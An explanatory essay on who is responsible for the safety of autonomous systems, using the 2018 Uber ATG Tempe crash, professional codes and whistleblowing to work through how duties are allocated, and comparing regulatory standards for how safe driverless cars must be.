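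Building on Hart, Porter and colleagues divide role responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, and hold that an AI system can have only tasks. Software may have the task of detecting pedestrians, but if it fails, only people can have neglected a duty. They also propose four tests for a role's duties. Each duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer who must both meet a delivery date and make sure the product is safe may have duties that fail the last test.

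### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision. *The problem of many hands*, published by Oxford University Press, describes it as a gap between collective and individual responsibility, where a group seems responsible for an outcome but it is hard or impossible to assign a share of that responsibility to each member.

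TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* describes firefighters' clothing made from a promising new material that becomes carcinogenic on contact with washing powder. An employee who cleans the outfits dies of cancer. Four people contributed, including the person in charge of cleaning and the director of the fire brigade, who hired the designer, but none of them seems to be at fault. The puzzle is mostly about blame after the fact, but before anyone wore the clothing, the director could have made it somebody's job to ask how people would wash it.

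*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap from new AI systems can be reduced to the problems of many hands and collective agency. Davis, by contrast, rejects the argument from many hands as a fallacy. He observes that engineers can avoid responsibility by pointing to "technology" or "the organization", much as other people point to fate. He is right that working in a large team does not cancel an engineer's duties, but she still needs to find out which duties are hers.

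### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in order to prevent others, and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains the record of what the car's software registered as it approached her at about 44 miles per hour:

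| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
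| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. ATG had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although people at the company knew about this hazard. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare vehicle operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

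The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. ATG had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for situations that needed hard braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. In that second the car travelled nearly 19 metres. After the delay, ATG's design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually. The operator touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

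The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which ATG had arranged to switch off whenever ATG's software was driving. It did this because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures probably overstate how well the system would have performed. But ATG worked with Volvo to solve both problems after the crash, which suggests that it could have tried harder before.

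The operator was the remaining safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, ATG had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, on the grounds that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler. The change let ATG run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone streamed a television show for the entire trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, including 26.5 seconds at a stretch on the road where the crash happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react.

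ATG could have found this out earlier, because it had a camera pointing at the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them. But supervisors rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked the videos of this operator, who had received a performance award a few months before.

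ATG had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for safety as well as for running the tests, but had no experience in safety management. Nobody outside the company made up for this. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment, but did not require one or evaluate those it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car.

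In 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to address their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

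### Mapping the findings to roles

In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) asked of each NTSB finding whose role it concerned, what duties that role had, and whether the NTSB considered it a cause of the crash. Their table has 17 entries, 11 of them marked as causes. Six of the 11 concern ATG, three concern regulators and lawmakers, one concerns the operator and one concerns the pedestrian. These counts do not measure anyone's share of the responsibility, because they deliberately did not judge how much each cause mattered, so "lack of safety culture" and "driver attentiveness" each take up one row.

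The column for legal duties identifies no specific duty that applied to the six entries about ATG, which include the disabled braking and the missing second operator. General principles of risk assessment covered most of the six, but no law required anyone to show a regulator that ATG had followed them.

They also drew the accident as a bow-tie, a diagram that engineers use to plan safety measures. The event that engineers want to avoid, in this case a pedestrian in the car's path, goes in the middle. The threats that could lead to it and the barriers meant to stop them go on the left, and the barriers that could still reduce the harm go on the right. They chose this method because, unlike most others, it allows engineers to write a responsible role beside each barrier. Even so, the diagram named only ATG, the operator and the emergency services. It left out the regulators, the lawmakers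 and the company directors whose pressure to deliver, according to an earlier analysis, had contributed to the crash. It did not show the second operator either, and only implied their absence. Engineers normally draw the barriers they have, so they can easily overlook a missing one.

Some duties in the mapping also depended on one another. The operator could follow her training only if ATG had trained her well, and ATG's design was safe only if she stayed alert. Ryan Conmy and colleagues point out that someone can therefore pass risk to another role while doing their own job. They propose adding an argument about roles to the safety case. The team writing it would have to show that they had identified every role that could contribute to a risk, worked out how, and reduced those contributions to an acceptable level. The proposal is a template based on one accident that the NTSB had already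 investigated, and it is still an open question whether a team could find the missing roles in advance.

### Allocating the duty before an accident

A team can nonetheless do much of this in advance:

1. List the hazards.
2. For each hazard, name everyone who could reduce it, including people outside the company.
3. Write down what each of them owes, specifically enough that someone could check whether they did it.
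4. Mark every duty that works only if someone else does theirs.
5. Give one person responsibility for the whole, with the power to stop the work.

For the hazard that killed Herzberg, a person crossing away from a crosswalk, the result for ATG might have looked like this:

| Role | What it owes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction engineers | Software that expects people to cross anywhere and remembers where they were | Operators' reports of what happens on the road |
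| Braking engineers | Hard braking even when it can only soften a collision, or evidence that false alarms would be worse | An operator who can react in time |
| Engineers who adapt the car | Volvo's braking left on, or something equally good in its place | Volvo's help with radar and brakes |
| Vehicle operators | Attention to the road, and prompt takeover | Short shifts, useful alerts, a second person |
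| Supervisors | Regular checks of every operator's video | Time to do it, and managers who act on it |
| State officials | A review of the test plan before testing starts | Honest information from the company |
| Head of safety | A check that all these duties fit together, and a halt if they do not | Independence from the people running the tests |

ATG could have included this hazard in such a table before the crash, because it was already teaching operators about it.

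ATG's plan would have looked weakest in the third column. The braking delay relied on an alert operator, but ATG then removed the second operator, who might have kept the first alert, and supervisors seldom looked at the videos. Each decision made sense by itself, whether it was meant to reduce false alarms, reduce radar interference or put more cars on the road. But each made the others more dangerous, and nobody was assigned to notice this. If the team had written down that the braking design depended on the operators, the manager who wanted to drop the second operator would have had to consult the braking engineers first.

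Two aims can conflict in the second and third steps. According to a project on research networks by 4TU, a Dutch research group, the division should be complete, so that someone is responsible for every moral issue, and it should be fair. The easiest way to make it complete is to give all the remaining responsibility to whoever comes last. At ATG this was the operator, who had to cover whatever the software could not do. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, as reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions another option, which is to give responsibility to the agent in the best position to bring about the result. This is sensible, but who is in the best position changes over time. One second before impact, only the operator could have done anything, and she could have done very little, whereas a dozen engineers and managers could have done much more six months earlier.

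Regulators also have to decide how specific to be in the third step. *Regulation or Responsibility?* (Coeckelbergh, 2006) compares rules that prescribe a measure, such as a firewall every six metres on a ship, with rules that set a goal and leave engineers to justify how they reach it. Compliance with a prescribed measure is easy to check, but engineers may come to treat following the rule as the aim and stop thinking about the risk. Setting a goal makes them think about the risk but leaves them unsure what the regulator will accept. In 2018 there was too little experience with driverless cars to prescribe much, so setting goals was more realistic. Arizona had set no rules or goals for ATG's tests beyond ordinary traffic law.

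Under the fifth step, the head of safety looks for duties that nobody has and for decisions in one team that undermine another's, but does not do everyone's work or take all the blame. ATG's head of operations was badly placed to do this because the same person was in charge of getting the tests done. After the crash, ATG set up a separate safety department and moved operator training into it.

### Cause, role, law and blame

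In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter and colleagues suggest asking four questions in order: who or what caused the event, what each person's role required, who is legally liable, and who is morally responsible. The answers differ in the Tempe case, but people who discuss the crash often confuse the questions. On the paper's account, someone is a cause if they contributed a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. ATG's engineers, the operator and Herzberg herself could all meet this low standard. Being a cause is necessary for liability and for blame, but it is never enough for either.

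Legal responsibility fell almost entirely on the operator. In March 2019 prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on its civil liability. McDermid and Porter's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* includes a legal commentary by their colleague Phillip Morgan, who thought a criminal case against the company had always been unlikely to succeed. In Britain, for example, corporate manslaughter requires fault by senior management. Morgan also noted that an employer normally pays for an employee's negligence, so victims can get compensation without having to prove anything about the software. As a result, a court may never examine how the company tested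 its cars.

McDermid and Porter wondered whether a person could do the operator's job. Experts had told them that people can concentrate on monitoring for 10 to 30 minutes at most, and the system she was monitoring had been in autonomous mode for 19. In tests by Volvo, drivers knew that the car would not react to emergencies and that they would have to brake, but only a third braked promptly. Another third waited to see what the car would do, and the rest never braked. If "ought" implies "can", it seems wrong to make someone responsible for something she will probably fail to do.

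This argument is stronger as a criticism of the job than as a defence of the operator. The show was already playing when she set off, so her attention did not fade after 19 minutes. Porter and colleagues imagine a remote operator who loses the connection to a crewless ship just before a collision. He is not morally responsible for failing to steer, because he could not have steered, but he may be responsible for failing to radio a warning to the other ship. Likewise, the Tempe operator could do almost nothing in the last second, but she chose to start the show. Her choice does not excuse ATG, which had already caught 18 operators using phones and so had every reason to expect another case. Critics call someone in her position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a wider failure.

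### What professional codes require

Engineers have duties beyond those in their job descriptions. Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a teaching text, describes protecting and promoting the public's welfare as the core moral commitment of engineers and computer scientists. It says that codes of ethics list many of their obligations but not all.

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers tells members to hold public safety paramount. If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The 2018 revision of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society for computing professionals, requires members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. It says that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act,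 but that careless reporting can also do harm. It also asks for extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess those risks often as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. This requirement is very close to prospective responsibility for a system's future safety, and it applies almost directly to a grocery robot that learns.

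The codes are weakly enforced. A civil engineer who signs off a bridge usually needs a licence and can lose it, whereas most software developers have no licence, and the ACM can at most expel them. Knowing the code may not change developers' decisions much either. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas and told some of them to consider the code. The answers of those who were told to consider it did not differ noticeably from the others' answers. Answering a survey is very different from facing a manager before a launch, but the result gives little reason to think that handing out a code is enough.

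### Whether developers regard safety as their job

Widder and Nafus (2023) found a more basic obstacle when they interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. The engineers often did not think it was within their power, ability or responsibility to answer the questions for developers in responsible AI guidelines, such as how a system might harm people. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts that others can reuse. A person who writes a general image classifier may never learn whether it is used in a photo album or a car. The engineers tended to see harm as the concern of people earlier or later in the chain.

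The engineers were right that someone who doesn't know how others will use a component cannot say whether it will be safe there, but it doesn't follow that they owe nothing. The developer of the classifier can record what images it learned from and where it performs badly, and the car company can refuse to use it without that information. Ryan Conmy and colleagues give an example of what happens otherwise, in which engineers train a car on a database of over 100,000 pictures of road signs. Some are wrongly labelled, and the curators never expected anyone to use the database for driving. Conmy and colleagues suggest that the engineers who chose the database may be more to blame than the people who compiled it.

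Twenty-seven interviews are too few to show how common the attitude is, and not all the interviewees worked on dangerous machines. But evidence about engineers in general is consistent with the interviews. *Training Watchdog Engineers* (ASEE Prism, 2021) reports a survey in which less than a quarter of employed engineers had learned about their responsibilities to public welfare during their engineering education. One master's student, asked whether engineers should consider social inequalities, replied that engineering is "neutral". People who have never been told about a duty may well fail to notice it, so a manager who divides up the work can hardly rely on each engineer to discover it alone.

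### When an engineer disagrees with a release

Suppose a company has divided the duty well, and an engineer still thinks the system is not ready. She might be wrong, and the person responsible for the whole system may have evidence that she lacks. Her obligation depends on how serious the danger is, how good her evidence is, and what the others do when she tells them.

An engineer who suspects a safety problem should at least record it in writing, with her evidence and a note of what would settle the matter. This takes little effort and keeps the concern from being lost as it passes between teams. If her manager does nothing, she should take the concern to someone who can delay the release, as the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch tried to do. She may also have to refuse to sign. Others rely on her approval of a test result, so if she signs one she does not believe, she exposes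 them to a risk they cannot see. Refusing a task is harder to justify if she merely dislikes the product, but no job can oblige her to vouch for something she thinks is false.

Disclosure to outsiders is the most drastic step. The philosopher Richard De George proposed a widely used set of conditions for it in a 1981 essay on the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He argued that engineers may go public if the product will do serious harm to the public, they have told their superior, and they have exhausted the channels inside the firm. They are *obliged* to do so only if they also have documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

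The last condition is hard to meet because few people can know beforehand whether anyone will listen. Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm and usually suffer badly for trying. He based the obligation on complicity instead, arguing that people should speak out when their own work contributes to a serious wrong. For autonomous systems, Davis's version seems to fit the engineer who built the dangerous part, while De George's is more useful for deciding when an outsider should listen to her. An engineer also need not exhaust every channel before speaking out if the car is going out tomorrow.

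In December 2018 the technology news site The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager at ATG, Uber's self-driving operation, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. Miller warned that the test cars were regularly in accidents that caused damage, and criticised both the technology and the operators. Pausing tests while someone looks into a warning takes only a day, although five days is little time to deal with the email and the NTSB's count shows that other drivers caused most of the recorded collisions. After the crash, ATG introduced a procedure that lets any employee report a safety concern and request a suspension of testing.

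Several laws now protect people who go further:

- **US vehicle safety law** has since 2012 forbidden carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers to retaliate against employees who report defects or breaches of safety rules. A separate programme can pay them between 10% and 30% of large penalties that result.
- **California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act**, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the developers of the largest AI models who work on the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally.
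- **The EU's Whistleblower Directive** has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act or if the public faces imminent danger.

These protections have gaps that matter for autonomous systems. The American list leaves out companies that only run fleets built by others. California's law covers catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, so a machine that endangers one pedestrian at a time falls outside it. Whistleblower laws also work best when somebody has broken a rule. Ryan Conmy and colleagues found that ATG broke no law when it removed the second operator in 2017, so a worker who wanted to report the change would have struggled to cite a violation.

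Many people object that such duties hold individuals responsible for an organisation's failings. Coeckelbergh notes that engineers may report a problem that political, economic or bureaucratic structures then prevent anyone from fixing. In *It's about Power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, and found that insecure jobs and company incentives often kept even relatively powerful engineers from resolving their ethical concerns. A company that praises employees for speaking up, but leaves the release date to a manager whose bonus depends on it, is asking those employees to make up for a conflict of interest it created.

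The objection is a good reason not to treat whistleblowing as a safety measure. A company that needs its staff to risk their careers to stop a dangerous release has already failed to allocate the duty properly. But the objection does not excuse an engineer from raising a concern by email. The four tests for a role's duties help to determine how much more she must do. Almost anyone can record a concern and refuse to sign a false statement, but a junior employee whose visa depends on the job may be unable to do more. Someone with more power should do what she cannot reasonably do. The executive who reads her email has fewer excuses because, unlike her, he can stop the cars.

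## How safe the system must be, how sure its makers must be, and who must prove it

An executive who can stop the cars also has to know when to stop them. Every car carries some risk, and nobody knows exactly how much, so he needs a limit on the risk and a rule for how sure he must be that the cars are within it. When his engineers disagree, he also needs to know which side has to produce the evidence.

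### Acceptable risk and required confidence

People often treat the limit on risk and the required confidence as one question. Suppose a regulator accepts at most one serious injury per million miles, and three companies apply to run driverless taxis:

| Company | Miles driven so far | Serious injuries | Injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 million | 75 | 1.5 |
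| C | 50 million | 25 | 0.5 |

Company A has the best record but the weakest evidence. If its cars injured two people per million miles, twice the limit, they would have about a 14% chance of completing their first million miles without an injury. The cars may well be safe enough, but A is not yet entitled to say so. Company B has plenty of evidence that its cars are too dangerous. Only Company C passes both tests. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and Kalra and Paddock estimate in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles or more.

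One could merge the two thresholds by averaging over the uncertainty. Suppose A's engineers see a 90% chance that their cars cause 0.5 injuries per million miles and a 10% chance that a hidden fault raises this to 10. The expected rate is then 1.45, which is over the limit, so a single test gives the right answer. This works if the engineers can defend the 10% figure, but for a new kind of machine that figure may be little more than a guess. The average also obscures how the harm would occur, because all the cars run the same software and so either all of them have the fault or none do. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, worry that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company managed to reverse it.

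Burton and colleagues concede that for autonomous systems it is hard even to know how much confidence in their safety to require. It seems reasonable to require more where a mistake would be worse or harder to undo. A company might discover in service that its pavement robot bumps into people's shins, apologise and fix it, but it should not wait until a forty-tonne lorry is in service to discover a fault in its braking.

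### Risk as low as reasonably practicable

British safety law generally requires those who create risks to reduce those risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the classic case, from 1949, a miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner could omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

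ALARP requires a company to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable, even after its product is good enough. If a car is already twice as safe as human drivers and a cheap sensor would prevent one more death a year, the company has to fit the sensor. Uber's self-driving division would probably have failed this test in Tempe whatever its crash rate, because it switched off Volvo's automatic braking when it could probably have found a way to keep it.

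ALARP sets no upper limit on risk. If no affordable measure would make a very dangerous machine safer, its risk is already as low as is practicable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines the principle with upper limits, and its 2001 guidance suggests that an industrial activity should not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000. ALARP also does not count other benefits as a reason to accept more danger. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, give the example of software that improves security by detecting hackers but makes a system's safety harder to demonstrate.

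American and European regulators instead use the standard of "absence of unreasonable risk". In the United States, this means weighing how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether a safer design was feasible. Koopman and Widen think the two standards are more similar than they look. In practice, regulators applying either one tend to ask whether a company should have reduced a particular danger further, and pay less attention to the overall rate of harm.

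### Fewer harms than the average driver

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry proposed that the authorities license automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks. If the technology achieves it, the risks that engineers cannot remove may be acceptable.

The standard is easy to explain, starts from a danger that people already live with, and avoids a demand for perfection that would keep useful cars off the road. But it is hard to decide which human drivers to compare the machine with. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a driverless car that only matches it drives worse than a sober, attentive adult.

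Differences in roads and vehicles also complicate the comparison. Koopman and Widen note that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A company whose cars keep to good roads in fair weather could therefore appear several times safer than the statewide average, even if its cars drive no better than the people around them. Its cars will also be new, whereas the average American car in their example is 12 years old and lacks modern safety equipment.

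Koopman and Widen call one version of this problem a "risk subsidy". Suppose a company's cars have 10% fewer fatal crashes than the average, but the whole improvement comes from their automatic emergency brakes. If these cars are slightly more dangerous with the computer driving than with a person driving, the benefit of the brakes offsets the harm from the computer's mistakes. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall of an automation feature that drivers had to supervise, which estimated an 11% higher crash rate with the feature on than with it off, although the cars still did much better than the national fleet.

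A good average safety record does not excuse a particular act of dangerous driving. A court will not acquit a drunk driver who ran a red light just because he had driven for forty years without a crash, and Koopman and Widen would hold computer drivers to the same rule. They would also count crashes for which the machine was not legally to blame. If robotaxis brake for no visible reason and other drivers rear-end them twice as often as they do human-driven cars, the street has become more dangerous, even if the law blames the other drivers every time. Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient.

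### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a more demanding comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and something safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. In later workshops, members of the public liked this standard more once they understood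 that it was higher than the average driver's. These figures come from the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation document for the draft principles.

The draft requires the cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. Officials rejected a higher standard, partly because nobody had defined a measurable one and partly because it might delay the cars and any lives they save. They also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because British fleets are too small to show whether they meet one, crash records are unreliable in some areas, and collisions can be counted only after the cars are released.

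The draft therefore describes how a vehicle should behave, which includes obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, and taking particular care around the people most at risk in a collision. An examiner can check this behaviour before the vehicle is released. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, similarly defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

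The weak point is that the government infers safety from behaviour. It expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible for people, because an examiner who watches a woman drive well for forty minutes can assume that she will still recognise a pedestrian the next day. The examiner could not assume this of the image classifier that labelled the same object a person in one video frame and a road sign in the next, even if it had passed the test. Good behaviour in an examination is some evidence that a machine is safe, but the examiner also needs evidence that it will not fail in ways that human drivers never do.

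### Legal standards in late 2026

The British principles are still a draft. The UK government asked for views on them by 9 September 2026 and promised a higher standard than the average driver's (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the final version should go before Parliament in 2027, depending on the consultation's outcome.

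The UN regulation of June 2026 uses almost the same standard. It requires safety at least equivalent to that of a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation cannot bind anyone before early 2027, because countries have six months to object before it counts as adopted, according to a United Nations notice (2026) about the draft, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July. In June, UN News had expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month.

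Manufacturers must work out for themselves what the regulation's comparison with a human means. According to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers compare their system with data about drivers, descriptions of good driving, or both. It doesn't treat any of these options as better, but manufacturers would have to explain their choice. Under a parallel UN text meant for countries such as the United States, regulators could respond to a doubtful safety case by demanding demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

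The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March. Unlike the British draft, the 2022 version included a number, suggesting that one death per ten million hours of operation might serve as an indicative limit for market introduction. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that would be one death per 300 million miles. Koopman and Widen put the rate at one death per 192 million miles for all British driving and one per 74 million for American driving.

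By contrast, under American federal law as Koopman and Widen described it in 2024, manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards, and no authority has to approve it before sale. The road safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall if a feature poses an unreasonable risk, usually after many complaints and sometimes after several injuries. In January 2026, the US delegation praised the UN text and said it would publish the text for public comment.

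### RAND's case for early release

Each of these standards could block a car that would have saved lives. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many lives could be lost this way. They compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

They ran a model through 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair in detail:

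| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair of scenarios, about 520,000 more people die if autonomous vehicles are released later rather than earlier. According to the passages of the report in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives over* (2017), early release saved more lives over the long run in every future the report considered, and over roughly the first 15 years in nearly all of them.

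Very little of this benefit comes from the cars that go on sale in the first year. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars had covered 1% of the miles and been 10% safer, they would have prevented about 37 of those deaths. The rest of the 1.1 million depends on what happens afterwards, which the model does not predict. Users supply their own assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how many people buy them and how much more people then drive, and the model calculates the consequences (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*).

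The case for early release depends most on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. If developers could make them nearly perfect without selling many, waiting would do much less harm. Kalra and Groves considered this possibility and found it implausible. Later evidence casts doubt on that judgment. The British consultation document cites research by Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its estimate for human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. That distance is tiny compared with the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year, so a developer can evidently make cars far more than 10% safer than human drivers without mass sales. However, Waymo needed about fifteen years and chose the cities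 where its cars would drive. A defender of early release could still argue that wider use would have brought faster progress.

Kalra and Groves were also more cautious than their headline figures imply. Kalra warned that public anger over one crash, even by a fairly safe car, could halt the industry and so cause more deaths than anything else. They recommended in their report a middle ground between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a company developing autonomous vehicles and said that this had not influenced the work.

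A larger problem is that the model covers only how much risk is acceptable. It assumes the car is 10% safer, but a company has to decide without knowing whether that is true. Small improvements are also the hardest to establish. A car that prevents four in five crashes can be distinguished from human drivers fairly soon, but it takes a great deal of driving to distinguish a car that prevents one in ten from one that is slightly worse than a person. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. So if a regulator adopted the 10% rule and also required strong evidence, cars that only just met the rule might still have to wait for years.

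### When deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise

Suppose that driverless cars replace most human drivers in a city, with this effect on deaths each year:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 50 | −37.5% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 | −20% |

The cars have a positive risk balance, and a company could truthfully advertise that they save twenty lives a year. Koopman and Widen object to averages like this one because they hide harm shifted from one group to another. In one of their own, starker examples, total deaths halve but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. RoSPA, Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, likewise warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences.

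The best defence of the cars is that pedestrians and passengers are often the same people. Someone who both walks and takes taxis faces more danger than before on foot and less in the car. She is safer overall if walking accounted for less than about 43% of her previous risk of dying on the road. Across the city, walking accounted for 20% of that risk, so most people probably gain and might well vote for the change.

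People who mostly walk lose out. They include children, people who cannot afford a taxi, and people whose eyesight has never allowed them to drive. A person who never gets into a car has a 50% higher risk of death, which he did not agree to, and gets nothing in return. The passengers chose their ride and benefit from it.

Menon and Alexander argue that anyone who shifts risk from some people to others must justify the shift explicitly, even if the total risk falls. They compare it to compulsory vaccination, which saves many lives but harms a few vulnerable people. Driverless cars look harder to justify than vaccination, because a vaccinated child usually gains some protection from the disease, whereas our pedestrian gets no safer when passengers do.

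Consent cannot be a strict condition, though. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could drive. But they can reasonably claim a higher priority when engineers choose between designs. If the cars could avoid the ten extra deaths by slowing down near crossings, and this made journeys only slightly longer, the company should slow them down, as ALARP already requires.

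The choice is harder when protecting pedestrians means more deaths overall. Imagine a second design under which 20 pedestrians and 65 people in vehicles die each year. That is five more deaths than under the first design, but neither group is worse off than it was with human drivers. An expert group advising the European Commission would favour the second design, because it recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Someone who counts only total deaths would favour the first. The British draft is vaguer. Vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", but the draft does not define "disproportionate". A 50% rise in risk to pedestrians would still be hard to defend under any reading.

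The second design seems better for a company to choose, because a company has no standing to sacrifice ten pedestrians to benefit its customers. But if protecting the pedestrians meant forty more passenger deaths, it would be hard to tell the passengers' families that the groups had to stay in balance. People exposed without consent are therefore owed more than a lower average risk, but they are not owed a guarantee that their own risk will never rise.

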